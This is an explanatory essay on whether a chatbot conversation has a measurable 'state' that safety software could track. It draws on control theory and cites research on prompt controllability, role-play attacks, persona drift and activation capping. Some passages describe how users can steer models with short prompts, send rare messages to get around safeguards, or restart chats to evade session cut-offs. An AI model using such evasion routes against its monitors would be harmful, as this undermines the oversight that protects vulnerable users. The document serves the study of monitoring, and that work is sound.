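# Whether a Conversation with a Language Model Has an Identifiable State for Safety Control

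## How a conversation runs, and what safety control needs to know about it

In control engineering, the state of a system is a summary of its past sufficient to predict how the system will respond to future inputs. A swinging pendulum's state is two numbers, its angle and its speed, and someone who knows both can ignore everything the pendulum did earlier. Autopilots and reactor controllers estimate a state and act on the estimate. Since 2023 researchers have applied the same mathematics to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because they hope to keep long conversations safe. That hope depends on a conversation having a state that someone can find and measure. Whether it does is an open question, and the answer depends on who is measuring and what they want to predict.

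Suppose a company runs a homework-help service on such a model, and one user has reached turn 12, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. The first few turns were about an essay. At turn 5 the user mentioned not sleeping, and at turn 8 they said nobody at home would notice if they left. At turn 12 they ask a routine factual question about a common medicine. The company must decide whether to let the chat continue. Its staff can't read every transcript, so it wants software to update a number or short record after every turn and compare it with a limit.

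The simplest candidate is the number of turns. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a February 2023 notice to early users of the company's search chatbot, introduced a cap of five turns per session because very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". Counting turns takes almost no computation, but it can't distinguish the twelve-turn conversation above from twelve turns of help with a spreadsheet.

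Safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. In August 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions". But the content of the earlier turns matters more than length. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training meant to make the model treat a request differently when earlier messages show distress. In OpenAI's internal tests on long conversations, the model's score for giving the intended safe reply rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where the user might harm someone else. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The direction makes sense, though, because the question about the medicine means something different after turn 8 than it would alone. A useful quantity therefore has to retain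 some information from turn 8.

### How a reply comes about

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its context window is the stretch of tokens it can process at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts their limit at up to a million tokens. Everything in the request counts towards the limit, including documents and the results of tool calls (such as a web search or a program the model ran), and so does the reply. The window usually opens with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not see. The system prompt comes from the operator, the company that offers the service. The operator is sometimes also the developer, the company that trained the model.

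Nearly all chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. At every token position a transformer computes one long vector of numbers per layer. These vectors are the hidden activations, and a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the vectors of earlier positions. The last layer yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, which is known as sampling. In the form that Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, use, the probability of token y is in essence

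p(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ_v exp(z_v / T),

where z_y is the logit of y, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. Low temperatures concentrate the draw on the top-scoring token, and in the limit of zero the software always picks it. The new token joins the sequence and the cycle repeats. To avoid recomputing everything for each token, the software keeps the attention vectors of earlier tokens in a store called the key-value cache.

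The network does not change between turns. With each new message, software feeds it the whole conversation up to that point, and its reply becomes part of the next input. Turn 5 affects turn 12 because its tokens, or something derived from them, are still in the context window. Because replies are sampled, a conversation at turn 12 has many possible continuations, and a controller can at best predict their probabilities.

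The transcript on the user's screen omits the reasoning tokens that many current models generate before and between the visible parts of a reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page for programmers, says these tokens take up space in the window even though the company's programming interface does not show them. In its example, the software discards them after each step and keeps the visible text. Anthropic's *Context windows* says reasoning from earlier turns is similarly dropped from what Claude processes later. Newer Claude models, however, seem to keep old reasoning tied to the exact text before it, since Anthropic's *Context editing* says that when a customer's software edits an earlier turn, the edit can invalidate the reasoning in every later reply. So two conversations can look identical on screen and still differ in what the model processes at turn 12.

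### Where the system ends

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines a dynamical system by a set of possible states, a set of actions open to the controller, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. Control engineers usually add a disturbance term for outside influences the controller does not choose.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, fit a language model into this mould one token at a time. They take the whole token sequence x(t) as the state. At each step the outside world either supplies a token u(t) or supplies nothing, and the rule is

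x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), if u(t) is a token;
x(t+1) = x(t) + x′, if u(t) is empty, where the model samples x′ given x(t).

The plus sign means "append", and the output is the most recent r tokens. Unlike a pendulum's state, this state gets longer with every step. The user and the model also take turns writing to a single sequence, whereas a push and gravity act on a pendulum at the same time.

Over a whole conversation, the inputs are user messages and tool results, and the outputs are replies and actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. This assumes that the system is the model alone. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a blog post that accompanies the work of Bhargava and colleagues, makes the same assumption and treats unpredictable user input as a disturbance. An operator may prefer to define the system as the model, its tools and the user together. The only inputs are then those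 the operator sets, such as the system prompt and the decision to cut the session off, and the user's next message becomes part of the system's behavior.

The choice of boundary changes what a state has to contain. If two people produce identical sets of twelve turns, one while researching a novel and the other in earnest, and the hidden text is also identical, then the two conversations are in the same state under the narrow boundary, which includes only the model. Given the same thirteenth message, the model has the same probability of giving any particular reply. Under the wide boundary, which includes the user, the states differ because the two people will send different thirteenth messages and do different things with the answers. An operator can use the narrow boundary to put an upper limit on the chance of a harmful answer to a given message, but not to predict whether the user will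 come to harm, however much access it has to the model.

The boundary also affects how to interpret a quantity that researchers have tracked. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions both as the default assistant and in 275 roles, such as bard, ghost or consultant. They averaged the hidden activations for each role and subtracted the mean of the roles from the average for the default assistant. The result is a direction in activation space, and projecting a reply's activations onto it gives a number for how assistant-like the reply is. They then had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The number stayed fairly steady during help with coding and writing, but it fell for all three models in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

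This is close to the dial the homework service was asking for, but it is weaker than it looks. A numerical encoding of the latest user message predicted quite well where the next reply would land on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its earlier position. The test is indirect, since the regression did not include the earlier position as a predictor. They also note that user messages depend on the conversation so far. Much of the drift may therefore come from the user's messages becoming more troubled, with the model responding afresh to each one. That would hardly count as a drifting state within the narrow boundary.

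The link with harm is moderate too. Lu and colleagues followed each of 2,750 opening turns with each of 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the position on the axis after the opening turn and the share of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, which leaves roughly three quarters or more of the variation unexplained. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

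### Who can see what

The user sees the visible text. An operator that rents its model also sees the system prompt, the logs and the record of tool calls. A developer can read the hidden activations and the weights, the learned numbers that define the network. The literature on outside scrutiny calls the middle level of access "grey-box", but papers define it differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for the operator's view, with logs and prompts but no internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to internals, including logits and activations. The terms "user", "operator" and "developer" are less ambiguous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, meaning queries and outputs without internals, as typical of most current third-party evaluations,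 so outside evaluators mostly see what a user sees.

This rules out the Assistant Axis for the homework service, because computing the number requires activations. An operator that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machines can read the activations, as a developer can. An operator that rents access to a model may not even have the whole text, since some developers withhold the reasoning tokens.

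### What a controller can do

Vernade and colleagues distinguish open-loop control, which follows a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what the system does, from closed-loop control, which acts on observations. Microsoft's five-turn cap was open-loop. The homework service wants closed-loop control. Its software can block an input, alter the computation or stop the session once the tracked quantity crosses the limit.

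An input filter can block a user's message before it reaches the model. Soatto and colleagues want a second filter on the output, because a user who can send arbitrary text could in theory extract the model's weights from its replies. A filter that checks each message separately would let the question about the medicine through.

Altering the computation covers anything that changes how the model arrives at its reply. The gentlest way is to add text. OpenAI now has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes about worrying earlier context, which ChatGPT draws on only when a serious safety concern makes them relevant. A developer can intervene deeper, as Lu and colleagues do with a method they call activation capping. It checks where the activations fall on the Assistant Axis and pushes them back if they have slipped below a threshold τ:

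h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation vector at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v. If the projection is at least τ, the minimum is zero and h stays the same; otherwise, the formula adds enough of v to raise the projection to τ. Lu and colleagues applied this cap at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability.

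Stopping the session may be the worst choice in the case of the homework service, even though it looks cautious. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes an ability to end chats that the company gave two models as a last resort against persistent abuse. Anthropic directs the models not to use it when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Stopping also has a limited effect, because the user can immediately open a new chat, or go back, edit an earlier message and branch off from there. They keep what they learned the first time, even though the token history has ended or rewound. OpenAI has faced a related problem, in that the signs of risk may come up in one conversation and the request that matters in another.

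### State, observability, identifiability and controllability

This literature uses four terms from control theory that are easy to confuse. The state is a summary of the past that, together with future inputs, predicts future outputs as accurately as the whole past does. A system is observable if its inputs and outputs determine its initial state. A model of the system is identifiable if the kind of data available would determine it, up to a change of coordinates that leaves its predictions the same. A system is controllable if inputs can steer it from any state to any other.

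Work on language models as control systems began with controllability. In May 2023, Soatto and colleagues published what they believed was the first formal definition of it for these models. They started from news reports of a chatbot that users had talked into a "state of mind" in which it produced spooky or outrageous sentences. They concluded that, under their assumptions about training, a suitable choice of prompts can steer a model to any meaning. In October, Bhargava and colleagues reported experiments on Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. Given a passage of Wikipedia text, a prompt of ten tokens or fewer could make the model produce the correct next token at least 97% of the time. Controllability is as much a problem for a safety controller as a help, because the user can also steer the model with prompts. It also doesn't help anyone identify the current state of a conversation.

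*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field from the cybernetics of the 1940s onwards, and *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) surveys language models that work inside the control loops of networks and machines. Nosrati and colleagues treat the token sequence as the state when they discuss prompts, and the hidden activations across the model's layers when they discuss its internal dynamics. The homework service stores most of the token sequence itself, but it cannot read the activations as long as it rents its model.

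## What makes something a state

Calling the token sequence or the activations a state is a proposal that can be wrong. Vernade and colleagues take the set of states as given, which suits their running example, a simulated robot with six joints, because an engineer can list the joint angles in advance. Nobody has such a list for a conversation, so the state has to be inferred from the only thing available, a record of inputs and outputs.

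Two conditions decide whether something qualifies. The first is the one from the opening definition, prediction of the system's response to future inputs. Rojas and Wachel (2022), in *On state-space representations of general discrete-time dynamical systems*, credit it to the control theorist R. E. Kalman, who asked for the smallest set of values that achieves it. The second condition is that someone can update the state from its old value and the newest input and output alone, without going back to the record. Let h_t be the history before turn t, a_t the input at turn t, y_t the output, and z_t the proposed state, which is some function of h_t. In symbols close to those of Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, the conditions are

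P(y_t | h_t, a_t) = P(y_t | z_t, a_t)
z_{t+1} = φ(z_t, a_t, y_t),

where φ is a fixed rule. If both hold, z_t covers the whole future and not only the next turn, because one can predict an output, update, and predict again. The turn count meets the second condition easily (φ adds one) and fails the first. Kalman's word "smallest" is an extra demand, since a bulky summary can meet both conditions too.

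### Histories that no future can tell apart

There is a standard way to build a state from a record, and it goes back to work by the mathematician Anil Nerode in 1958. Two histories are Nerode equivalent if every possible continuation produces the same outputs after either of them:

h ~ h′ if and only if out(h, w) = out(h′, w) for every future w,

where out(h, w) stands for the outputs during w when w follows h. This sorts all histories into classes, and the class of a history serves as its state. It meets the prediction condition by construction. It also meets the update condition, because two equivalent histories stay equivalent after the same event a. Any future w of the longer histories is the future "a, then w" of the shorter ones, and no future of the shorter ones separates them.

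A realization is a state model that reproduces a system's input-output behavior. Rojas and Wachel prove that every deterministic system that runs in discrete steps has one, provided its outputs don't depend on later inputs and its response doesn't depend on when it is run. Their proof uses the Nerode classes as the states. They also prove that this realization is minimal. In any other realization of the same system, each state the system can reach belongs to exactly one Nerode class, and each class contains one or more such states.

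A chat model samples its replies, so it isn't deterministic, but we can treat it as deterministic by counting each sampled token as an input and the next-token probabilities as the output. The weights stay fixed during a chat, so the theorem then applies, and every conversation has a state in this sense. This is of limited use, because the classes form an abstract set without coordinates, and there may be as many classes as histories. The classes are manageable when there are finitely many of them. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) sets out the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which a machine with finitely many states can reproduce the model's behavior if and only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per class.

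### A rule about deletions

Suppose an assistant manages a user's files and only three kinds of event matter. In event R, the user says "ask before each deletion". In event C, the user confirms a deletion. In event D, the assistant deletes something, which uses up a confirmation if there is one. R cancels any unused confirmation, and two confirmations in a row count as one. For each D, the output is whether that deletion broke the rule.

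| Class now | After R | After C | After D | Does that D break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Rule, none unused | No rule | No rule | No |
| Rule, no unused confirmation | Rule, none unused | Rule, one unused | Rule, none unused | Yes |
| Rule, with an unused confirmation | Rule, none unused | Rule, one unused | Rule, none unused | No |

Trying three futures on one history from each class tests whether these are three different states. An entry of 1 means that the last deletion breaks the rule.

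| Class | Example of a history | D | DD | RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | (nothing yet) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule, no unused confirmation | R | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule, with an unused confirmation | R C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without a rule, the assistant can delete freely until R arrives, so only RD ends in a breach. With a rule and nothing confirmed, all three futures end in a breach. With an unused confirmation, the first deletion is allowed but a second is a breach.

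The rows differ, so a state model needs at least three states, and the first table shows that three are enough. There are infinitely many histories, but each falls into one of the three classes. For instance, the history R C D D C R C is in the same class as R C, so a controller that enforces only this rule can treat the two alike from then on.

A single bit that records whether a deletion now would break the rule fails the update condition, even though it predicts the next deletion perfectly. The bit is 0 both when there is no rule and when there is a rule with an unused confirmation. After one deletion, the correct bit is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the old bit doesn't determine which. A check that looks only one step ahead would never reveal this failure.

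The number of states also depends on details of the rule that few users would think to specify. If confirmations accumulated, so that three in a row covered three deletions, then k and k + 1 confirmations would lead to different states for every k, because k + 1 deletions would be covered in the second case but not the first. There would then be infinitely many states.

### Counting coordinates instead of states

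The second table is part of a much larger one, called a Hankel matrix, which has a row for every history and a column for every future that ends in a deletion. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, writes its entries as H[x, y] = s(xy), where s assigns a number to each sequence of events and xy is the history x followed by the future y. Here s(xy) is 1 if a deletion immediately after xy would break the rule, and 0 otherwise.

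The rank of the matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The 3 × 3 block above has determinant 1, so its rows are independent, and the full matrix has only those three kinds of row. Its rank is therefore 3. Kiefer proves that the rank equals the smallest number of states of a weighted automaton that computes s. The "states" of such an automaton are coordinates in a list of n numbers, which the automaton multiplies by a fixed matrix at each event.

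For the deletion rule, the three numbers can be the predictions for D, DD and RD themselves. Call them (p, q, r). The updates are

after R: (r, r, r)
after C: (0, q, r)
after D: (q, q, r).

Starting from (0, 0, 1), which means no rule, the event R gives (1, 1, 1), C gives (0, 1, 1), and D gives (1, 1, 1) again. The controller can discard the transcript. The third number is always 1, so it never distinguishes between classes, and two bits are enough to store the state. It still counts towards the rank because a purely linear update needs a 1 to copy. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) calls a small set of futures like these, whose predictions determine all the others, core tests, and calls the list of their probabilities the predictive state.

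When outputs are random, the table's entries become probabilities. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) calls this version the system-dynamics matrix, with histories as rows and futures as columns. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) calls the matrix's rank the linear dimension of the system and points out that a model built on hidden states needs at least that many states. A table of a language model's logits can have the same layout.

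In the deletion example the rank happens to equal the number of classes, but in general the two differ. A gently swinging pendulum has infinitely many states, but two numbers describe each of them, and its order, the number of coordinates a linear model needs, is 2. For a linear system the Hankel matrix takes a simple form, which *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs* (2026) presents as a special case of a table for nonlinear systems. The first row lists the system's responses to a single pulse, a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and each later row starts one place further along the series. If the response halves at every step, each row is half the row above it, so the rank is 1 and the state is a single number.

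The coordinates of a state have no fixed meaning. Kiefer shows that two minimal weighted automata with the same behavior differ only by an invertible matrix that converts one automaton's list of numbers into the other's, and *Partial-realization theory and algorithms for linear switched systems* (2010) contains the corresponding result for systems that switch between several linear rules. Two teams could therefore each find a correct three-number state for the same assistant and disagree about every number in it, and there would be no fact about which team's second coordinate represents the confirmation.

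### The state depends on the output

The deletion example has three states because the operator is asking about the last deletion. If the operator asks instead whether the assistant has ever broken the rule, there is a fourth class for conversations where it has, and no later confirmation moves a conversation out of that class. If the operator wants to predict the assistant's exact words, the folder names, the user's language and whether the user dislikes bullet points all matter, so there are far more classes.

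*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2026) defines two inputs to a language model as equivalent only relative to the model's current weights, a range of contexts, and a function, chosen by the analyst, that keeps the relevant part of the model's behavior. Under this definition, two inputs that share an output label are not equivalent if they differ in other relevant behavior. For example, an input with no rule and an input with an unused confirmation share the label "next deletion allowed", but that doesn't make them equivalent.

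This is why it makes sense to look for a safety state, the smallest state that suffices to predict the safety outcome rather than all future text. For the homework service in the earlier example, the safety state must include the remarks from turns 5 and 8, but not the user's thesis about *Macbeth*.

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that a state for a narrow purpose can be much smaller than the transcript. Its language-model agents would normally reread their whole history before each action, but instead they read a record that a short program updates at every step. An automated search, guided by a language model, looked for programs that shrank the record while keeping the agent's success rate. On two collections of text-based tasks, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the average input to the agent fell by up to 71%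 and 57% respectively. The success rate changed by +1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3).

Chittepu and colleagues judge a record by whether it preserves success at the task, and they chose this criterion knowing that it is the loosest of three. The strictest requires the agent to choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities as before, the next requires the same success rate, and theirs only forbids a drop in that rate. They prove that each looser criterion admits every record that the stricter ones admit, so loosening the criterion never makes the smallest acceptable record larger. This looseness is a problem for safety, because a record that leaves out "ask before each deletion" would pass if the agent completed just as many tasks without asking. The strictest criterion would rule this out, because the inequality behind the proof holds for any yes-or-no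 result of the episode, including a breach. The statistics are also too coarse for safety, because if one conversation in a hundred ended in harm, an increase of 1.8 percentage points would nearly triple the rate.

A small safety state may still need to record a very old event. If R comes at the start and the next 500 events are all deletions, the first event still decides whether the 501st deletion is a breach. A window of the most recent n events therefore fails for every n, because after n deletions it contains only deletions, whether or not there was ever a rule. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) uses a finite window as a simple example of an updatable summary that isn't good enough for optimal control. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* (Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel, 2025) shows that a controller with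 a finite window can come close to the best possible one under a condition called filter stability, which roughly means that the starting point stops mattering to an observer's estimate as new observations arrive. A sensor that tracks a drifting boat may satisfy this condition, but a standing instruction continues to matter however many events follow it.

Details that look interchangeable can also turn out later to differ in ways that matter. Park and Choi illustrate this with a result from probabilistic inference. If a summary keeps only the size of a group of identical cases, and later evidence splits the group, the summary doesn't determine which case falls on which side. For example, an assistant's record might contain "user confirmed three deletions" but not the file names. If the user then writes, "Actually, keep the tax ones," the record doesn't identify which files to keep.

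Free-text input makes this problem much worse. A user might next write, "If my first message mentioned a Tuesday, you may delete the folder without asking." Whether the next deletion breaks the rule would then depend on a detail that was previously irrelevant, and a user could write such a message about nearly any detail. If the state has to account for every possible future message, almost no two histories are equivalent, even for this one narrow outcome. The exact safety state of an open-ended conversation may therefore be almost as large as the conversation itself. Making it smaller requires either limiting which future messages are considered or tolerating some error.

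### States that are only nearly right

Subramanian and colleagues supply a framework for that tolerance. They begin with the information state, which answers to a controller's needs and not to the wish to predict everything. A function of the history, z_t, is an information state if for every history and every action a_t

E[c_t | h_t, a_t] = E[c_t | z_t, a_t]
P(z_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t),

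where c_t is the cost at time t and E stands for the average. (They write of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) So z_t must suffice to predict the cost and to predict its own next value. It need not predict the next output. In one of their examples a system has two parts that evolve separately, and only the first affects the reward. The first part is an information state, even though it is useless for predicting the second. If c_t is the safety outcome, then the smallest information state is the safety state. Subramanian and colleagues note that the full history always qualifies and that whether anything smaller does depends on the system.

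The approximate version allows an error in each condition. The predicted cost may be off by up to ε, and the predicted distribution of the next state may be off by up to δ on some chosen measure of distance between distributions. Let α_t be the largest possible error in the predicted total cost from time t to the last step T. Subramanian and colleagues prove that

α_t = ε_t + ρ_{t+1} δ_t + α_{t+1}, with α_{T+1} = 0,

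is a valid bound, where ρ_{t+1} measures how much the predicted future cost can vary with the next state. Each step adds its own two errors to those of all later steps. A controller that acts on the approximate state does at most 2α_t worse than the best controller that reads the whole history.

Suppose the service scores a single yes-or-no outcome at the end of a chat, and δ is the largest error in the probability of any event about the next state. The error bound at the first turn is then ε + (T − 1)δ. If both errors are 0.01, the predicted probability of harm is off by at most 0.12 in a chat of 12 turns, which may be tolerable. At 100 turns the bound reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing. If the service instead counts harmful replies, the bound is Tε + δT(T − 1)/2, which is 0.78 replies at 12 turns and 50.5 at 100. Actual errors may partly cancel, but a certificate can rely only on these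 upper limits.

The error bounds ε and δ must also hold for every history, so a low average error on test conversations doesn't establish them. Estimating them from data is a separate problem.

The framework does help with the message about Tuesday if the operator draws the wide boundary, which includes the user. The user's message is then an output with a probability, and a message that almost nobody sends adds very little to δ. The narrow boundary instead requires the conditions to hold for every possible user message. The wide boundary works for ordinary users, but someone trying to get around the safeguards will send the rare message on purpose, and its probability is then no longer small.

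For that reason some control theorists prefer to drop probabilities. In *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems*, Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023) argue that many safety-critical applications need a guarantee for each run of a system, which an expected cost can't give. Their earlier version of the theory, *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (2022), replaces the distribution of the next state with the set of possible next states. In that version, ε is the error in the worst possible final cost, and δ is the distance between the set that the full history allows and the set that the approximate state allows. The bound again grows by one term per step. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) extends the idea to systems that run indefinitely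 and uses one ε for both errors.

The worst-case version of the theory is uninformative when applied literally to a language model. The formula that turns logits into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so any text can follow any history, and the worst case is the same for every history. The theory becomes informative only if someone chooses a probability below which tokens count as impossible.

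### The same-state test

The definitions lead to a simple experiment. A tester takes two histories with the same value of a proposed state, continues both with the same user messages and tool results, and compares the safety outcomes. Because the model samples its replies, the tester has to run each continuation many times and compare how often the outcome occurs. The tester can also insert identical assistant replies at every turn but the last, so that chance differences in earlier replies don't make the two conversations diverge.

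The single bit has already failed this test. It has the same value for no rule and for an unused confirmation, but the future DD has different outcomes in the two cases. The number of confirmations minus the number of deletions also fails. It is 1 for both R C and C R, but a deletion is fine after R C and a breach after C R, where the rule came later and cancelled the confirmation.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops a closely related test for settings where the true states are known. Its compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same true state. Its distinction test checks whether the accepted continuations differ in the right way after sequences that lead to different states. A continuation counts as accepted only if the probability of each token exceeds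 a threshold, which is the kind of cut-off that the worst-case theory needs. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' continuations included impossible streets and looked little like Manhattan, and the models' routes broke down when there were detours.

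Another of the paper's examples shows most clearly why next-step checks miss such faults. In a variant of Connect Four, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal as long as its column has room. If the columns are 1,000 disks tall, a "model" that picks columns at random and stores nothing about the board still makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. Two very different boards can allow the same moves for a long time, and only a sequence of moves long enough to fill a column reveals the difference.

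One of Kiefer's results implies a limit on how long the futures need to be. If a weighted automaton with n coordinates describes the system and some future separates two histories, then a future with at most n − 1 events before the deciding output also separates them. For the deletion rule, the limit is two events followed by a deletion. Nobody knows n for a conversation, so a tester who finds no difference has learned only that the futures they tried don't separate the two histories. A single difference larger than chance would explain is enough to reject the proposed state, or at least to show that it isn't exact.

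The choice of histories matters as much as the length of the futures. Two random chats with the same risk score usually won't differ in any way that affects safety. The homework service would learn more from a matched pair of chats that have the same score at turn 11, where only one user said at turn 8 that nobody would notice if they left. Both users then ask about the medicine. If the model gives unsafe answers more often in one chat than in the other, the score omits information that the controller needs.

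## The token history as the state

The homework service would be surest to pass the same-state test if it could record every token in the model's context, including the system prompt, tool results and hidden reasoning. If two chats had the same record, the model would compute the same probabilities for both, so no continuation could distinguish them.

The argument has three premises: the weights stay fixed during the conversation; given the weights, the next-token probabilities depend only on the context; and the next context depends only on the present one and the token that arrives. The first two premises establish the prediction condition and the third establishes the update condition, so the context is a state. Soatto and colleagues express the second premise by calling the network itself stateless, because it gives the same response to the same context, apart from randomness in sampling.

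### The window as a shift register

Bhargava and colleagues let the token sequence grow without limit. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, give it a fixed length instead:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + b u(t)
y(t) = φ(x(t))
u(t) = π(y(t)).

The first line describes a shift register, a row of slots whose contents move by one place at each step. The vector x(t) lists the contents of c slots, where c is the length of the context window. Each slot holds one token, written as a list of numbers. The matrix A moves every token by one slot and drops the oldest, and b puts the new token, u(t), into the empty last slot. The function φ is the transformer, which turns the whole window into the logits y(t), and π draws the new token from them. When a user or a tool supplies text, u(t) comes from outside instead. Blank tokens fill the unused slots early in a chat.

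With three slots, and one number per token for simplicity,

A = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 0 0 0] and b = [0; 0; 1],

where semicolons separate the rows. If the window holds (p, q, r) and the token s arrives, A x is (q, r, 0), and adding b s gives (q, r, s). Multiplying by A three times gives zero, so after three steps nothing of the original contents remains.

A and b are the same for every model with the same window. Everything that distinguishes one model from another is in φ, which is highly nonlinear and feeds back into u, so the first line's resemblance to the linear systems in a control textbook is misleading. Liu and colleagues add that x(t) is only a copy of the data, which could exist without any model, and reserve the phrase "mental state" for the activations.

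### A finite but enormous Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A model that generates text by itself fits this definition, and because the vocabulary and the window are both finite, so is the number of states. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove the equivalence for any such model, whatever its architecture. With T tokens in the vocabulary and room for K in the window, the number of states is

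N = T + T² + … + T^K = T(T^K − 1)/(T − 1).

For T = 2 and K = 3, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts. Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer with these values on a string of 40 zeros and ones, then prompted it with each context to get its 14 × 14 table of transition probabilities. At most one entry in seven can be above zero, because each context has only two possible successors.

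OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048 tokens, so it had about 10^9628 possible states. The blog post *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* gives the same figure. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of a million tokens has about 10^5,000,000. Storing a single state takes only about 4 kilobytes for GPT-3 and about 2 megabytes for the larger model.

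Most of these states are gibberish that no conversation will reach. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful contexts as roughly T·b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next. Even if b were only 10, GPT-3 would have about 10^2052 meaningful contexts.

Finite chains come with useful theorems, and one of them sounds reassuring for safety. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain eventually forgets how it began and settles into a single long-run distribution. After n steps, with n at least K, the remaining difference in any probability is at most

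(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. But for any starting window, the probabilities of all T^K possible successors add up to 1, so ε can't exceed 1/T^K. For GPT-3 that is 10^−9628, and the bound stays close to 1 until the model has generated something like 10^9628 windows of text. Even the 14-state toy needed 300 steps at a temperature of 1, and at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. A real conversation also has a user who keeps adding text, so it isn't this chain at all.

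### Where the premises fail

Hidden text is the mildest problem. The context is still a state, but the user doesn't have all of it, and Liu and colleagues prove that a hidden system prompt is enough to cause this. Anyone who can keep a complete record has the whole state. Whether outsiders can work out the hidden part from the replies is a separate question. Notes saved from earlier chats and documents fetched from a database behave the same way, because they become ordinary tokens once the software inserts them.

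Until then, they are outside the context. Suppose two users of a file assistant have identical contexts, and both ask it to open a file called notes.txt and follow the instructions inside. The files differ, so the next few turns do too. Under the narrow boundary, the contents of the file arrive as an input and the argument survives. An operator that wants to predict what the assistant will do before it opens the file has to widen the boundary and add the file to the state. That works for a folder the operator can copy, but not for a website or another company's database. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write the update of the context over one exchange as

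c_{n+1} = ψ(c_n, a_n, ι_n),

where c_n is the context, a_n the model's action, ι_n what the controller adds, and ψ the response of the outside world. They point out that ψ has an internal state of its own, which the controller can neither read nor write. Bhargava and colleagues remark that their token-based definition extends to retrieval and tools, but their experiments use neither.

The window can also overflow, in which case the shift register drops the oldest token. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* gives the example of a GPT-3 window filled with 2,048 zeros. The next token will almost certainly be another zero, which pushes out the first and leaves the context unchanged. The model is then in the same state as before, even if a person watching has counted 5,000 zeros and expects something to change.

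Text that has left the window has no further effect on the model's output, so the output can be predicted without it. But once "ask before each deletion" has dropped out, the context no longer shows whether deleting a file breaks a rule, even though it still gives the correct probability that the assistant will delete the file. The window of recent events had the same limitation in the deletion example. A state that is enough to predict the model's replies can therefore be too small to determine the safety outcome, even though it contains up to a million tokens. The operator can fix this by keeping its own log and counting the log as part of the state. The same applies when the software replaces old text with a summary.

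A silent model update violates the first premise. If the developer switches to a new version between turns 11 and 12, the same token history leads to different probabilities. The developer can easily fix the definition by adding the version number to the state. An operator that rents the model may never learn of the change, and even if it does, its estimates for the old version may be wrong for the new one.

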